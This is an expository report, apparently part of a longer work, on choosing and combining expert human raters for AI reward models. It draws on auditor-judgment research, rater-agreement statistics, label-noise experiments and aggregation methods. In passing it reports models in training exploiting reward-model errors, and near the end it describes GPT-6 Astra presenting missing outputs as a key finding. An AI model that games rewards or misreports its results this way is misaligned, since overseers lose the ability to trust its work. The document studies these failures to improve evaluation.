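Across two studies of auditors, more experience was consistently linked only to better self-insight. In the earlier study, 17 auditors from one national firm rated payroll controls. The more experienced tended to agree more with one another, follow a more predictable rule and have better self-insight. Hamilton and Wright tested a larger group in 1982. According to Kerr (1989), in *Information Integration in Audit Planning*, experience in that study had no relation to consensus, to consistency or to the weights auditors gave the cues.

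Seventeen people are too few to settle the question. In a group that small, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a weak one would usually go undetected, and a strong one could still be due to chance.

Other experiments that Kerr reviews had equally mixed results. In 1984 Nanni found that supervisors agreed with one another about controls more than did the seniors below them or the managers above them. Nanni argued that the benefits of experience level off and a manager's responsibilities then begin to shape the ratings. In the same year Krogstad, Ettenson and Shanteau studied judgments of materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter to people who read the accounts. Practising auditors concentrated on how much the error changed net income, while students spread their attention over several cues, agreed less with one another and were less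 consistent. But seniors and partners gave much the same judgments, so most of the learning seems to happen in the first few years.

Kerr had students, seniors and managers rate controls and then rate how much detailed testing a company needed. The table gives the average gap between two people's ratings, so a lower number means closer agreement:

| Group | Gap when rating controls | Gap when planning tests |
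|---|---|---|
| Students | 2.40 | 2.86 |
| Seniors | 2.77 | 2.12 |
| Managers | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Students agreed most about controls, which they had recently covered in class. Seniors agreed most about testing, and managers agreed significantly less than seniors did. Kerr suggests that seniors may have used shortcuts, or lacked the confidence to vary their ratings much from case to case. If they stayed near the middle of the scale, their ratings would be closer together even if their judgment were no better.

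The result also depends on the choice of measure. Kerr first compared correlations and found no significant difference between students and practitioners on either task. He then compared gaps, because correlations ignore how high or low people score. For example, one student planned an average of 36 hours of work and another planned 656, yet their plans correlated at 0.96. That is a good reason to look at gaps, but a result that appears only with gaps is less secure than one that appears with both measures.

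### Knowing the particular task

Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, argued that many of these experiments used tasks on which extra years of experience could hardly help. Separation of duties is one of the first things auditors learn, so an auditor after one year already knows it matters. The researchers had also chosen the cues in advance, so experience couldn't help auditors decide what to look for.

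Her own experiment compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one. Auditors with two years' experience regularly assess control risk, but they have little or no experience of assessing analytical risk, the chance that a review of patterns in the figures will miss an error. Bonner gave each auditor 16 cases of one kind or the other, with five cues per case, and calculated the mean correlation between auditors:

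| Task | About two years' experience | About six years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Control risk | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Analytical risk | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The more experienced auditors agreed more on both tasks, but the difference was about twice as large on the task that newcomers rarely do. Bonner used a version of the lens model equation to find out why. For two raters, it becomes

agreement = match between their weights × first rater's consistency × second rater's consistency + a small remainder

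On analytical risk, the newcomers disagreed with one another because they had different ideas about what mattered. They applied their own weights almost as consistently as the experienced auditors did (0.87 against 0.93), but their weights matched one another's far less closely (0.20 against 0.74). If their weights had matched as closely as the experienced auditors' did, with no change in consistency, their agreement would have been about 0.57 (0.74 × 0.87 × 0.87) instead of 0.17.

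When Bonner asked auditors to rank the relevant factors by importance, newcomers agreed with one another about as much as experienced auditors did, even though their ratings revealed very different weights. A recruiter who asks candidates in an interview what makes a good analytical review could easily hear the same answer from both groups and miss the difference.

The statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treated 521 pairs of auditors as separate observations when only 64 people took part. The difference in agreement, between 0.17 and 0.63, is still hard to dismiss. But the experienced auditors may have agreed partly because they had similar training, so their agreement doesn't by itself show that they were more accurate.

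A companion experiment distinguishes years of experience from knowledge more clearly. Bonner gave 66 other auditors lists of 16 factors, half of them relevant to the risk in question, and scored them on the number of relevant factors they identified minus the number of irrelevant ones they accepted. At one firm, experienced auditors scored higher than newcomers on analytical risk. At the other firm they did not, despite their years of practice. The first firm used a special form for assessing analytical risk, with detailed instructions on which factors count.

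The benefit of experience can also be narrow. Bonner describes a 1988 study by Butt in which experienced auditors were better than inexperienced ones at judging how often errors occur in accounts, but no better at judging how often words had appeared.

*Determinants of Auditor Expertise; Discussion* (Bonner, Lewis and Marchant, 1990) compares how well years of experience, knowledge and innate ability explain performance on several audit tasks. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and ability explained the differences between individuals better than experience did. This result fits a model by Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) in which ability and experience help people acquire knowledge, and ability and knowledge then determine performance. *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge* (1992) suggests that researchers so often fail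 to find a link between experience and performance partly because experience affects performance indirectly, through knowledge.

Experience could be only weakly linked to performance. If experience correlates at 0.5 with knowledge, knowledge correlates at 0.5 with performance, and there is no other connection, then experience correlates with performance at only 0.25. A study of 78 people, the size of Hamilton and Wright's, would have about a 60% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and a study of 17 people would have about a 16% chance, so one would expect such studies to give contradictory results.

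*Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* found high agreement and self-insight overall, but experienced non-specialists agreed less than specialists, and inexperienced non-specialists were less consistent. The experienced non-specialists were also the only group that considered separation of duties important. They may have carried over a rule from systems in which people, not software, processed the transactions. If so, they had learned from long experience to look for the wrong thing, and developers face the same risk when they hire veterans to rate work in a field that has changed.

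### Tasks that teach and tasks that don't

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that professionals' competence depends on the task as well as the person. Weather forecasters and livestock judges tend to judge well, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers tend to judge badly. Auditors and physicians do well at some of their tasks and poorly at others. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and finds out the next day whether it was right, and the weather follows stable physical laws. A psychologist who predicts how a patient will behave in five years may never learn the outcome, and the patient can change in the meantime.

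On this account, expertise needs repetition, feedback and rules that stay the same. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, explain the role of feedback using psychologist John Anderson's theory of learning. A new tax accountant starts with facts from courses and manuals and applies them slowly, by trial and error. With practice and feedback, the accountant corrects misunderstandings and turns the facts into quick routines for particular kinds of problem, which eventually become automatic. Without feedback, a person is unlikely to get beyond slowly applying textbook facts.

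Tax accountants can find out whether a plan to make a transaction tax-free succeeded, but auditors rarely learn whether they judged a company's controls correctly. When auditors trust the controls, they do fewer of the tests that could reveal a mistake. Davis and Solomon therefore question using experience as a measure of expertise in many accounting tasks.

Anderson's theory implies that the most skilled rater could write the least complete rubric, because people become less able to put their knowledge into words as it turns into routine. Hamilton and Wright found self-insight among experienced auditors, but this is only weak evidence against that implication, since auditors can learn the words for describing payroll controls from a textbook.

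Repetition alone can make judgments worse. Mascha and Miller (2010), in *The effects of task complexity and skill on over/under‐estimation of internal control*, had people of high and low skill assess control risk repeatedly. Their assessments became more accurate on complex cases, but on simple cases both groups increasingly overstated the risk. Many expert raters spend their days checking AI answers against short, simple criteria, and they could become too harsh in the same way. A developer can check for this by slipping answers from the first day into the last day's batch and comparing the ratings.

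People who rate AI answers get a lot of practice but little feedback. A lawyer who scores a contract clause, for example, seldom learns whether a court later enforced it. Long experience as a rater is therefore doubtful evidence of skill, and whatever skill the lawyer has must come mostly from legal work in which they found out about their mistakes.

### A score that needs no answer key

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can still measure whether a rater distinguishes between cases. Shanteau and David Weiss proposed a way to do this, called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index after them and the statistician William Cochran. A good judge should give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case seen twice:

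CWS index = variance between the rater's average ratings of different cases / variance between the rater's repeated ratings of the same case

(The full version multiplies the top by the number of repeats. This doesn't affect the ranking if everyone rates each case equally often.)

Suppose three auditors rate four payroll departments twice on a scale of 1 to 10. Investigators later establish that Department A had the worst controls and Department D the best. One auditor judges by the controls, another gives nearly everything a middling score, and the last judges by the number of employees:

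| | Judges by controls | Stays near the middle | Judges by headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A (worst) | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 9, 8 |
| Department B | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Department C | 6, 7 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Department D (best) | 8, 9 | 6, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Variance between departments | 6.67 | 0.17 | 8.83 |
| Variance between repeats | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CWS index | 13.3 | 0.7 | 35.3 |

The index is low, as it should be, for the auditor who stays near the middle. Simply checking how far repeated scores differ would have favoured this auditor over the one who judges by controls, because scores that stay near the middle have little room to vary. But the auditor who judges by headcount has the highest index of all, despite ranking the departments in exactly the wrong order. Headcount is easy to read off the page, so this auditor's ratings are very steady and well spread even though they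 have nothing to do with quality.

The index is therefore better for rejecting raters than for choosing them. A low value means the rater can't be tracking quality closely, provided the cases do differ in quality, but a high value means only that the rater is tracking something, which may not be quality. Repeated cases also need to be far enough apart that the rater has forgotten the earlier scores.

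### Senior analysts, junior analysts and students

Measured performance did rise steeply with seniority when Lu and colleagues gave 55 people the same valuation tasks as the AI models. Each person built three complete valuations, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100 by the same mixture of code, an AI grader and ranges from professional practice:

| Group | Average score | Mechanical criteria met | Judgment criteria met | Median time per valuation |
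|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 200 minutes |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 243 minutes |
| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 273 minutes |

Even the weakest senior analyst, who averaged 83.8, scored higher than the strongest junior, who averaged 76.6. Juniors were only seven points behind on mechanical criteria, such as whether the balance sheet balances, but 30 points behind on judgment, which is what developers most need professionals for.

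Unfinished work counted as zero, which explains some of the students' low average. They averaged 53.1 on the valuations they finished. The ranges from professional practice may also have favoured the seniors, who earned credit for choosing figures similar to those their peers choose. Lu and colleagues classified people by the professional network used to recruit them, so the gap could come from years of learning or from firms promoting their best analysts and losing the others.

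Most importantly, these people built valuations rather than rating them. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, so a junior who scores 66 as a builder may still be a good judge of someone else's balance sheet. The gap is more likely to persist when raters have to notice omissions. AI models in the study almost always defined free cash flow correctly, but only 2% of their valuations separated spending that maintains a business from spending that expands it. An analyst who wouldn't think to make that distinction probably won't notice that it is missing.

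### Trained raters, lay raters and AI graders

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support, is the most direct recent comparison of people with and without training. It had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. It then measured how much each answer soothed the poster, reframed the situation, and endorsed the poster's account of what happened and who was to blame. For example, "that sounds exhausting" soothes the poster, while adding "your sister is clearly selfish" endorses their account.

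Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 answers. Ninety-four American adults without such training scored a pool of 90 that included those 60, with about three people per answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max scored them as AI graders:

| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained rater with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
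| One lay rater with another | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| AI graders with trained average | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The figures for pairs of lay raters are ICCs and the rest are weighted kappas, which count a near miss as partial agreement. The two measures are usually similar. According to the formula for averaging raters, matching the reliability of one trained rater would take about ten lay raters on soothing, six on reframing and eight on endorsing. If a trained rater costs less than six times as much as a lay one, hiring the trained rater is the cheaper way to get reliable scores on all three.

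More lay raters would make the average steadier, but it would still reflect lay opinion. The majority of lay raters spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could be from 42% to 75%. The 30 were presumably among the clearer instances, since both trained raters had spotted them.

Lay raters also found answers about equally helpful whether the model had played a friend or a therapist (averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), even though it endorsed more and reframed less as a friend. Training a reward model on such preferences would do little to discourage endorsement. The strongest argument for paying trained raters is that they notice differences like this, which the average user misses and which averaging more users' ratings wouldn't reveal.

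It is less clear how far to trust the trained raters on endorsement. There were only two, and their agreement of 0.40 has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. A third trained rater might have missed some of the same instances that lay raters missed. Chi and colleagues also didn't test whether endorsement harms anyone, and they accept that agreeing with a user who has been wronged can be appropriate. Clinical training may help a rater notice that an answer takes the user's side, but that doesn't settle whether the answer should have done so.

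The AI graders agreed with the trained raters' average on endorsement more closely than the trained raters agreed with each other. An average of two people is easier to match than either person, so this doesn't show that the AI graders are better judges. But it does suggest that an AI grader checked against a small trained panel is a reasonable way for a developer to monitor endorsement across thousands of answers.

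### Whether expert labels improve a model more

Better ratings are worth paying for only if they lead to a better model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several earlier studies for the claim that, in many cases, reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters, and that only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If so, cheap labels are much less useful than they used to be.

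The claim depends on whether lay raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer 80% of the time and each lay rater does so 70% of the time. When the model and a single rater disagree, the rater's label is more likely to mislead the model than to correct it. But if the raters' mistakes are independent, the majority of five will be right about 84% of the time, which is enough to help. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that all five make, such as overlooking endorsement.

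Material from experts doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 146 selected attempts at valuing companies that were not in the test. Its score for valuation rose by 8.4 points, its score for assumptions fell by 4.9, and its overall score barely changed. Giving a model tables of the figures that analysts typically use in an industry raised its score for valuation judgment by 4.0 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that such data teaches a model the usual range of professionals' numbers, but not the judgment behind them. None of this work compares expert labels with cheaper ones bought for the same money, so the main reason to pay for expert labels is still what experts notice, rather than proven gains in training.

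### Choosing raters by test or by qualification

A test on the actual task shows more directly than a résumé how well someone can rate. A test for auditors who will rate memos on bank controls could use bank memos with planted errors and omissions, and include a few memos twice. The planted faults would reveal auditors who judge by headcount, and the repeats would reveal those who keep their scores near the middle. Agreement with other candidates is a poor substitute because the candidates may share a mistake.

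Tests are imperfect too, so a qualification still helps to identify strong raters. Suppose strong raters catch 80% of planted errors and weak ones catch 60%, and that 70% of licensed auditors but only 20% of other applicants are strong. The developer plants 20 errors and passes anyone who finds at least 14. Strong raters then pass 91% of the time and weak ones 25%. Among licensed auditors who pass, about 90% are strong, compared with 48% of the other applicants who pass. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 35, the shares who are strong rise to 96% and 72%, so the licence matters less as the test gets longer.

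When no one can check the answers, as with the right discount rate for a company, a developer has to rely more on candidates' background. Even then, the developer learns more by asking whether they have done this particular task recently, and whether they usually found out when they got it wrong, than by asking how many years of experience they have.

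## What rater disagreement does to a trained model

Even carefully chosen raters will give some conflicting labels, and the reward model has to turn those labels into scores. Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, and more data can make up for much of the loss. When raters apply different standards, more data doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the scores depend on which raters the developer hired.

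### How random mistakes change the scores

The usual formula for turning the gap between two scores into a probability of preference is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Training works backwards from the preferences to the scores. For two answers that many raters have compared, the best-fitting gap is

score gap = ln(share of labels for A / share of labels for B)

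If 90% of careful judgments favour answer A, the gap is ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. If slips of attention reverse a fifth of the labels at random, A's observed share falls to (0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.10), or 74%, and the gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

A still leads, and always will if careful raters favour it and slips reverse fewer than half of the labels. More labels therefore make the right order easier to see. When each label has a 74% chance of favouring A, a majority of five labels favours A 89% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 99.5% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard result that the sampling error of such estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many labels halve it.

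But extra labels only recover the order of the answers. The gap settles at 1.05, not at 2.20, and the largest gaps shrink the most:

| Careful judgments for A | Gap without mistakes | Gap with a fifth of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If a fifth of the labels are reversed, the gap between two answers' scores cannot exceed 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. A memo with a fatal error then scores only a little below a mediocre one.

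The size of the reward model's score gaps matters in the last stage of training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that ideal training multiplies the odds of writing answer A rather than answer B by e^(strength × score gap), where the developer sets the strength. At a strength of 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, and a gap of 1.05 by only 2.8. The developer can raise the strength to compensate for a smaller gap, but this also magnifies the reward model's errors. At a strength of 10, an accidental gap of 0.3 between two equally good answers multiplies the odds of writing the higher-scoring one by 20.

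Training also pushes a model toward answers that the reward model overrates. If 100 answers are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.25 on average. Liu and colleagues add that a model in training starts to write answers unlike any that raters compared, so a reward model that predicts existing labels well can still fail on the new answers.

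### What agreement implies about the labels

A developer rarely knows what share of labels is wrong, but can estimate it from how often raters agree. If one answer in each pair is right and raters' mistakes are independent, the calculation for GDPval's graders works here too:

chance that a rater is right = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If mistakes are equally likely whichever answer is right, two raters who agree 68% of the time each have a (1 + √0.36) / 2, or 80%, chance of being right, so a fifth of the labels are wrong. For 90% of labels to be right, the two raters would have to agree 82% of the time.

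These estimates are too generous if some comparisons are much harder than others. Suppose all raters get the same 36% of comparisons right and guess at random on the other 64%. Two raters will again agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but only 68% of their labels will be right.

Real data seems closer to this second case. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. *RLTHF* (2025) describes reversing the 25% of labels in the same collection that a trained model contradicted. The gap between the two figures shows how much such estimates depend on the method.

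Reversing those labels improved the model trained on them, so the change probably corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Reversing expert labels is riskier, because if a model hasn't learned to detect a legal flaw, its predictions will contradict the correct label from the one lawyer who noticed it.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores for mental-health replies raised their ICC from 0.269 to 0.525. By the same formula for averages, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists:

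number of raters = 0.80 × (1 − 0.269) / (0.269 × (1 − 0.80)) = 10.9

Doubling the panel again, to 22, would only raise the figure to 0.89.

The formula treats every difference between raters as error. If some psychiatrists require a disclaimer and others don't, the average rating from a panel of 11 will still be fairly repeatable, because another 11 drawn from the same mix would produce nearly the same average. That average reflects the mixture of standards among the psychiatrists, which would change if the developer recruited from a different hospital.

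The same thing happens with comparisons. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda score if it has unlimited labels and can score each answer separately. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Some developers first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote, which makes the ranking depend on how many of these head-to-head votes each answer wins.

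Consider three replies to a depressed user. One is warm and has no disclaimer, one is cautious and opens with a disclaimer, and one balances the two. Psychiatrists who put engagement first rank them warm, balanced, cautious. Those who want a disclaimer rank them balanced, cautious, warm. The result depends on how many of each the developer hires:

| Raters who put engagement first | Warm | Balanced | Cautious | Top reply, all labels | Top reply, majority votes |
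|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Balanced | Balanced |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Balanced | Warm |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Warm | Warm |

In the middle row, most raters prefer the warm reply to either alternative, but the balanced reply has the highest Borda score because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers and that critics think it rewards blandness. Shifting recruitment from 60% to 70% changes the winner.

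The choice of replies to compare can also decide the outcome. If the developer adds a near-copy of the cautious reply to the bottom row, the balanced reply's score rises to 0.77 and overtakes the warm reply's, even though no psychiatrist has changed their mind.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

A simple comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how strongly. If six of ten physicians slightly prefer answer A because it is clearer, and the other four think its drug dose could kill the patient, A still gets 60% of the labels and the higher score.

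More decisive raters can make this problem worse. Training favours the answer with the top Borda score, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts an upper limit on how much better, on average, the best answer could be. If a rater who finds A perfect and B worthless still picks B about a quarter of the time, the best answer can be at most 1.17 times as good as the one training favours. If the rater picks B less than 1% of the time, the limit rises to 6.4. Decisive raters choose the same way whether their preference is slight or strong, so their choices lack the occasional switches that reveal a hesitant rater's slight preference.

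One remedy is to ask raters how much better one answer is than the other. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained two reward models on the same data. The first was told only which answer was preferred, and the second was also told how strongly. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the first made 433 errors and the second made 282.

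Comparisons can also make a divided profession look indifferent. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes 60 simulated raters in three equal groups, which prefer concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Each group follows its preference 80% to 85% of the time. When the choice is between a concise answer and a detailed one, the first two groups cancel each other out. If the technical group has no preference between the two, the labels split evenly and the score gap is zero, as it would be if all 60 raters chose at random.

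A reward model trained on combined labels can't distinguish an even split among raters from indifference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model can't distinguish an even split from full agreement either, but that overstates the problem, because full agreement produces a large gap between the rewards for the two responses.

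Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater provide enough information to identify the types of rater in a population. In the simulation, a rater who chose by coin toss would favour the same style twice half the time, while a rater from the concise or detailed group would do so about 75% of the time. A developer who already has many labels from each expert can run this check without collecting more labels, provided the data records who gave each one.

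### Experiments with noisy and conflicting labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what bad labels do to a reward model. Their data rated the difference between two answers on a seven-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. They replaced some of the labels with random ones, trained a model with eight billion parameters on the result, and tested it on RewardBench. A random label reverses the preference about three times in seven, which gives the approximate share of reversed labels in the second column:

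| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | RewardBench average | Difficult chat questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.3% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% |

With about a fifth of the labels reversed, the reward model still scored the better answer higher three times in four, much as the theory suggests. Guessing would be right half the time. But accuracy fell by nine percentage points on difficult chat questions and by only two on safety questions. Professional work is probably more like the difficult questions, because the worse of two audit memos can still look competent.

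Moving labels by one step, for example from "better" to "slightly better", had no consistent effect. The average was 84.6% even when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label this way. Experts who exaggerate or understate a difference are therefore a smaller risk to a developer than experts who choose the wrong answer.

Methods that skip the reward model may be more sensitive to wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the performance of two such methods, DPO and SimPO, fell rapidly as the share of reversed labels rose. A modified version of DPO that estimates how likely each label is to be reversed performed well even as that share rose. However, the researchers had reversed the labels themselves, in a pattern the modified method could learn, and real experts' mistakes may be less predictable.

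These experiments added errors to existing data. Others used real disagreements between raters and tested different ways of combining their labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) had three annotators judge which of two chatbot replies was more engaging. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair, or on all the conflicting labels, still did well on a test of unanimous cases. This suggests that a developer can spend money on new comparisons instead of repeating old ones until everyone agrees. However, unanimous cases are likely to be the easy ones, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models judge close calls.

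Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested five ways of handling disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate the toxicity of AI responses from 1 to 5, with about three people per response, and used the ratings to train seven models. An AI grader then measured how much less toxic the models had become:

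| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than Ali and colleagues' claim that disagreement carries useful information. Keeping ratings separate was hardly better than averaging them, even though averaging hides who disagreed. Requiring full agreement did badly at least partly because people disagreed about some 85% of the responses, leaving only about 260 of 1,761 for training. The fairest comparison is between the average and one person's rating, since both provide one score per response. The average did much better, as expected if much of the disagreement is random error.

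The choice of raters also affected the model in this study. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings were more toxic by 0.035. That is less than half the difference between training on all ratings and training on the majority rating. The raters were members of the public, and no one has run a comparable experiment with rival schools of professionals.

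### Weighting raters by reliability

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues against both discarding all disagreement and keeping all of it, because some labels reflect a considered view and others are mistakes. A developer could try to separate them by giving more weight to reliable raters, as Alsagheer and colleagues recommend, though they did not train a model that way.

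Liu and colleagues describe how to build reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reliability × score gap))

When A scores 2.20 higher than B, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks A 90% of the time, one with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 75% of the time, and one with a reliability of zero guesses. If one rater is right 90% of the time and five others are each right 60% of the time, the developer should side with the first even when all five disagree with that rater, because the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the first rater's choice and the five together give odds of only 7.6 to 1 against it.

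The developer needs test cases with known answers to find out which raters are reliable. Estimating reliability from agreement with other raters is easier, but it treats raters who hold a minority standard as careless. In a panel where 70% of psychiatrists put engagement first, it would give less weight to those who want disclaimers and push the scores further towards the majority. A single reliability score per rater is also crude, since a tax specialist may be reliable on tax but poor on audit. Liu and colleagues cite newer methods that let reliability vary with the subject.

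### Predicting how much raters will disagree

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can only represent rater disagreement by narrowing the gap between two answers' scores. A reward model can instead predict an average score and a standard deviation for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone don't contain enough information to determine these values, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

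Their solution is to also label each answer bad, normal or good. If the boundary between bad and normal is at −1 and the one between normal and good is at +1, an answer that raters place above the lower boundary 84% of the time and above the upper one 16% of the time has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

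With these extra labels, a small reward model trained on one set of disputed comparisons scored 78% to 82% on RewardBench, compared with 72% for an ordinary model and 76% for one trained on majority votes. Models trained with its scores also kept improving, while some models trained with other reward models' scores began to exploit errors in those scores. But the extra labels came from another reward model or from AI graders, and the ordinary models didn't receive them, so some of the gain may come from the additional information rather than from predicting the spread.

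A developer who employs experts needs one more quick label per answer, but deciding what to do with the spread in ratings is harder. Fang and colleagues got better results when they chose answers by a cautious score, which subtracts part of the spread from the average. If the developer subtracts the full spread, an answer with an average of 4.0 and a spread of 1.0 scores 3.0 and loses to one with an average of 3.5 and a spread of 0.2, which scores 3.3. This is sensible when disagreement signals a possible error, but it also penalises a sound answer that one school of professionals dislikes.

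### Modelling each rater or choosing a standard

A developer can also train a model to predict each expert's ratings separately. This suits professional panels better than crowds, because a few experts each supply many labels. It is still difficult, and even after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on individual experts' scores, it matched those scores only a third of the time. If a model did predict every expert's ratings well, the developer would still have to decide whose ratings should guide the final model.

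One way to handle rater disagreement is to let the model's users choose which view it follows. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model "steerable" if it can adopt a chosen perspective. It distinguishes this from a model that presents the range of reasonable answers and from one whose answers match the distribution of views in a population. A steerable model seems the best fit for much professional work. A clinic, for example, could ask for a disclaimer in every reply. A model whose approach varies at random would serve a client who wants a tax memo poorly.

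Jafari and colleagues suggest that the developer of a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, should give more weight to experts whose outlook fits that purpose. They accept that this doesn't work for a general chatbot, whose next user might be curious or in danger. For the most disputed cases, they propose that the model behave more cautiously or that a person review the case.

If a developer keeps three standards separate and divides the same budget equally among them, each gets a third of the labels, which makes random error about 1.7 times as large. They also have to keep checking where experts disagree, because that changes with the model being rated. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' scores for GPT-5's replies were on average 0.92 points from their mean, compared with 0.76 for the next most disputed model.

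An organization also shouldn't settle questions of fact by choosing a standard. A hospital can reasonably decide how readily its chatbot refers people to a doctor, but if its experts disagree about whether a dose is safe, it needs to find out which of them are right.

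## Whether experts can judge AI work in their own profession

When experts disagree about whether a dose is safe, it is hard to find out who is right, even if a colleague prescribed it. It is harder if the dose came from an AI model that is better at pharmacology than they are. Much of the evidence on experts' reliability comes from short, simple cases written by people. The auditors in Ashton's study spent about a minute on each six-question checklist, while a professional rating an AI report may face 30 fluent pages with fewer mistakes than the rater would have made.

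The better the model, the less likely an expert's correction is to be right. Suppose an expert and a model answer the same yes-or-no questions separately, the expert is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Model's accuracy | How often they disagree | How often the expert is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 79% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |

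A developer who always sided with the expert would improve the first model and damage the third. But an expert can look up the rule a model's answer relies on or redo its calculation, and may catch an error they would have made themselves. The value of expert ratings for strong models therefore depends on how well experts check the answers.

### Errors that a quick reading misses

Checking AI work takes time. Each comparison in GDPval took more than an hour. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, has 50 tasks based on 1,789 files, or about 36 files per task. A rater who reads only the finished advice can't tell whether the agent overlooked something in the files.

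Reading the advice closely may not be enough either. In an example from the test, a client had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American tax law exempts up to $250,000 of the gain if the owner lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A rater who checked the agent's conclusion would have found it correct, and would have noticed the missing deadline only by considering what would happen if the sale fell through.

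The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, so its raters know the tasks well. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

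In one mistake that would have been easy to miss, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with the output limit set too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a model solves 80% of the problems it finishes, this mistake would lower its score to 62%, which looks like an ordinary result. A rater would have to examine the individual runs to see the problem.

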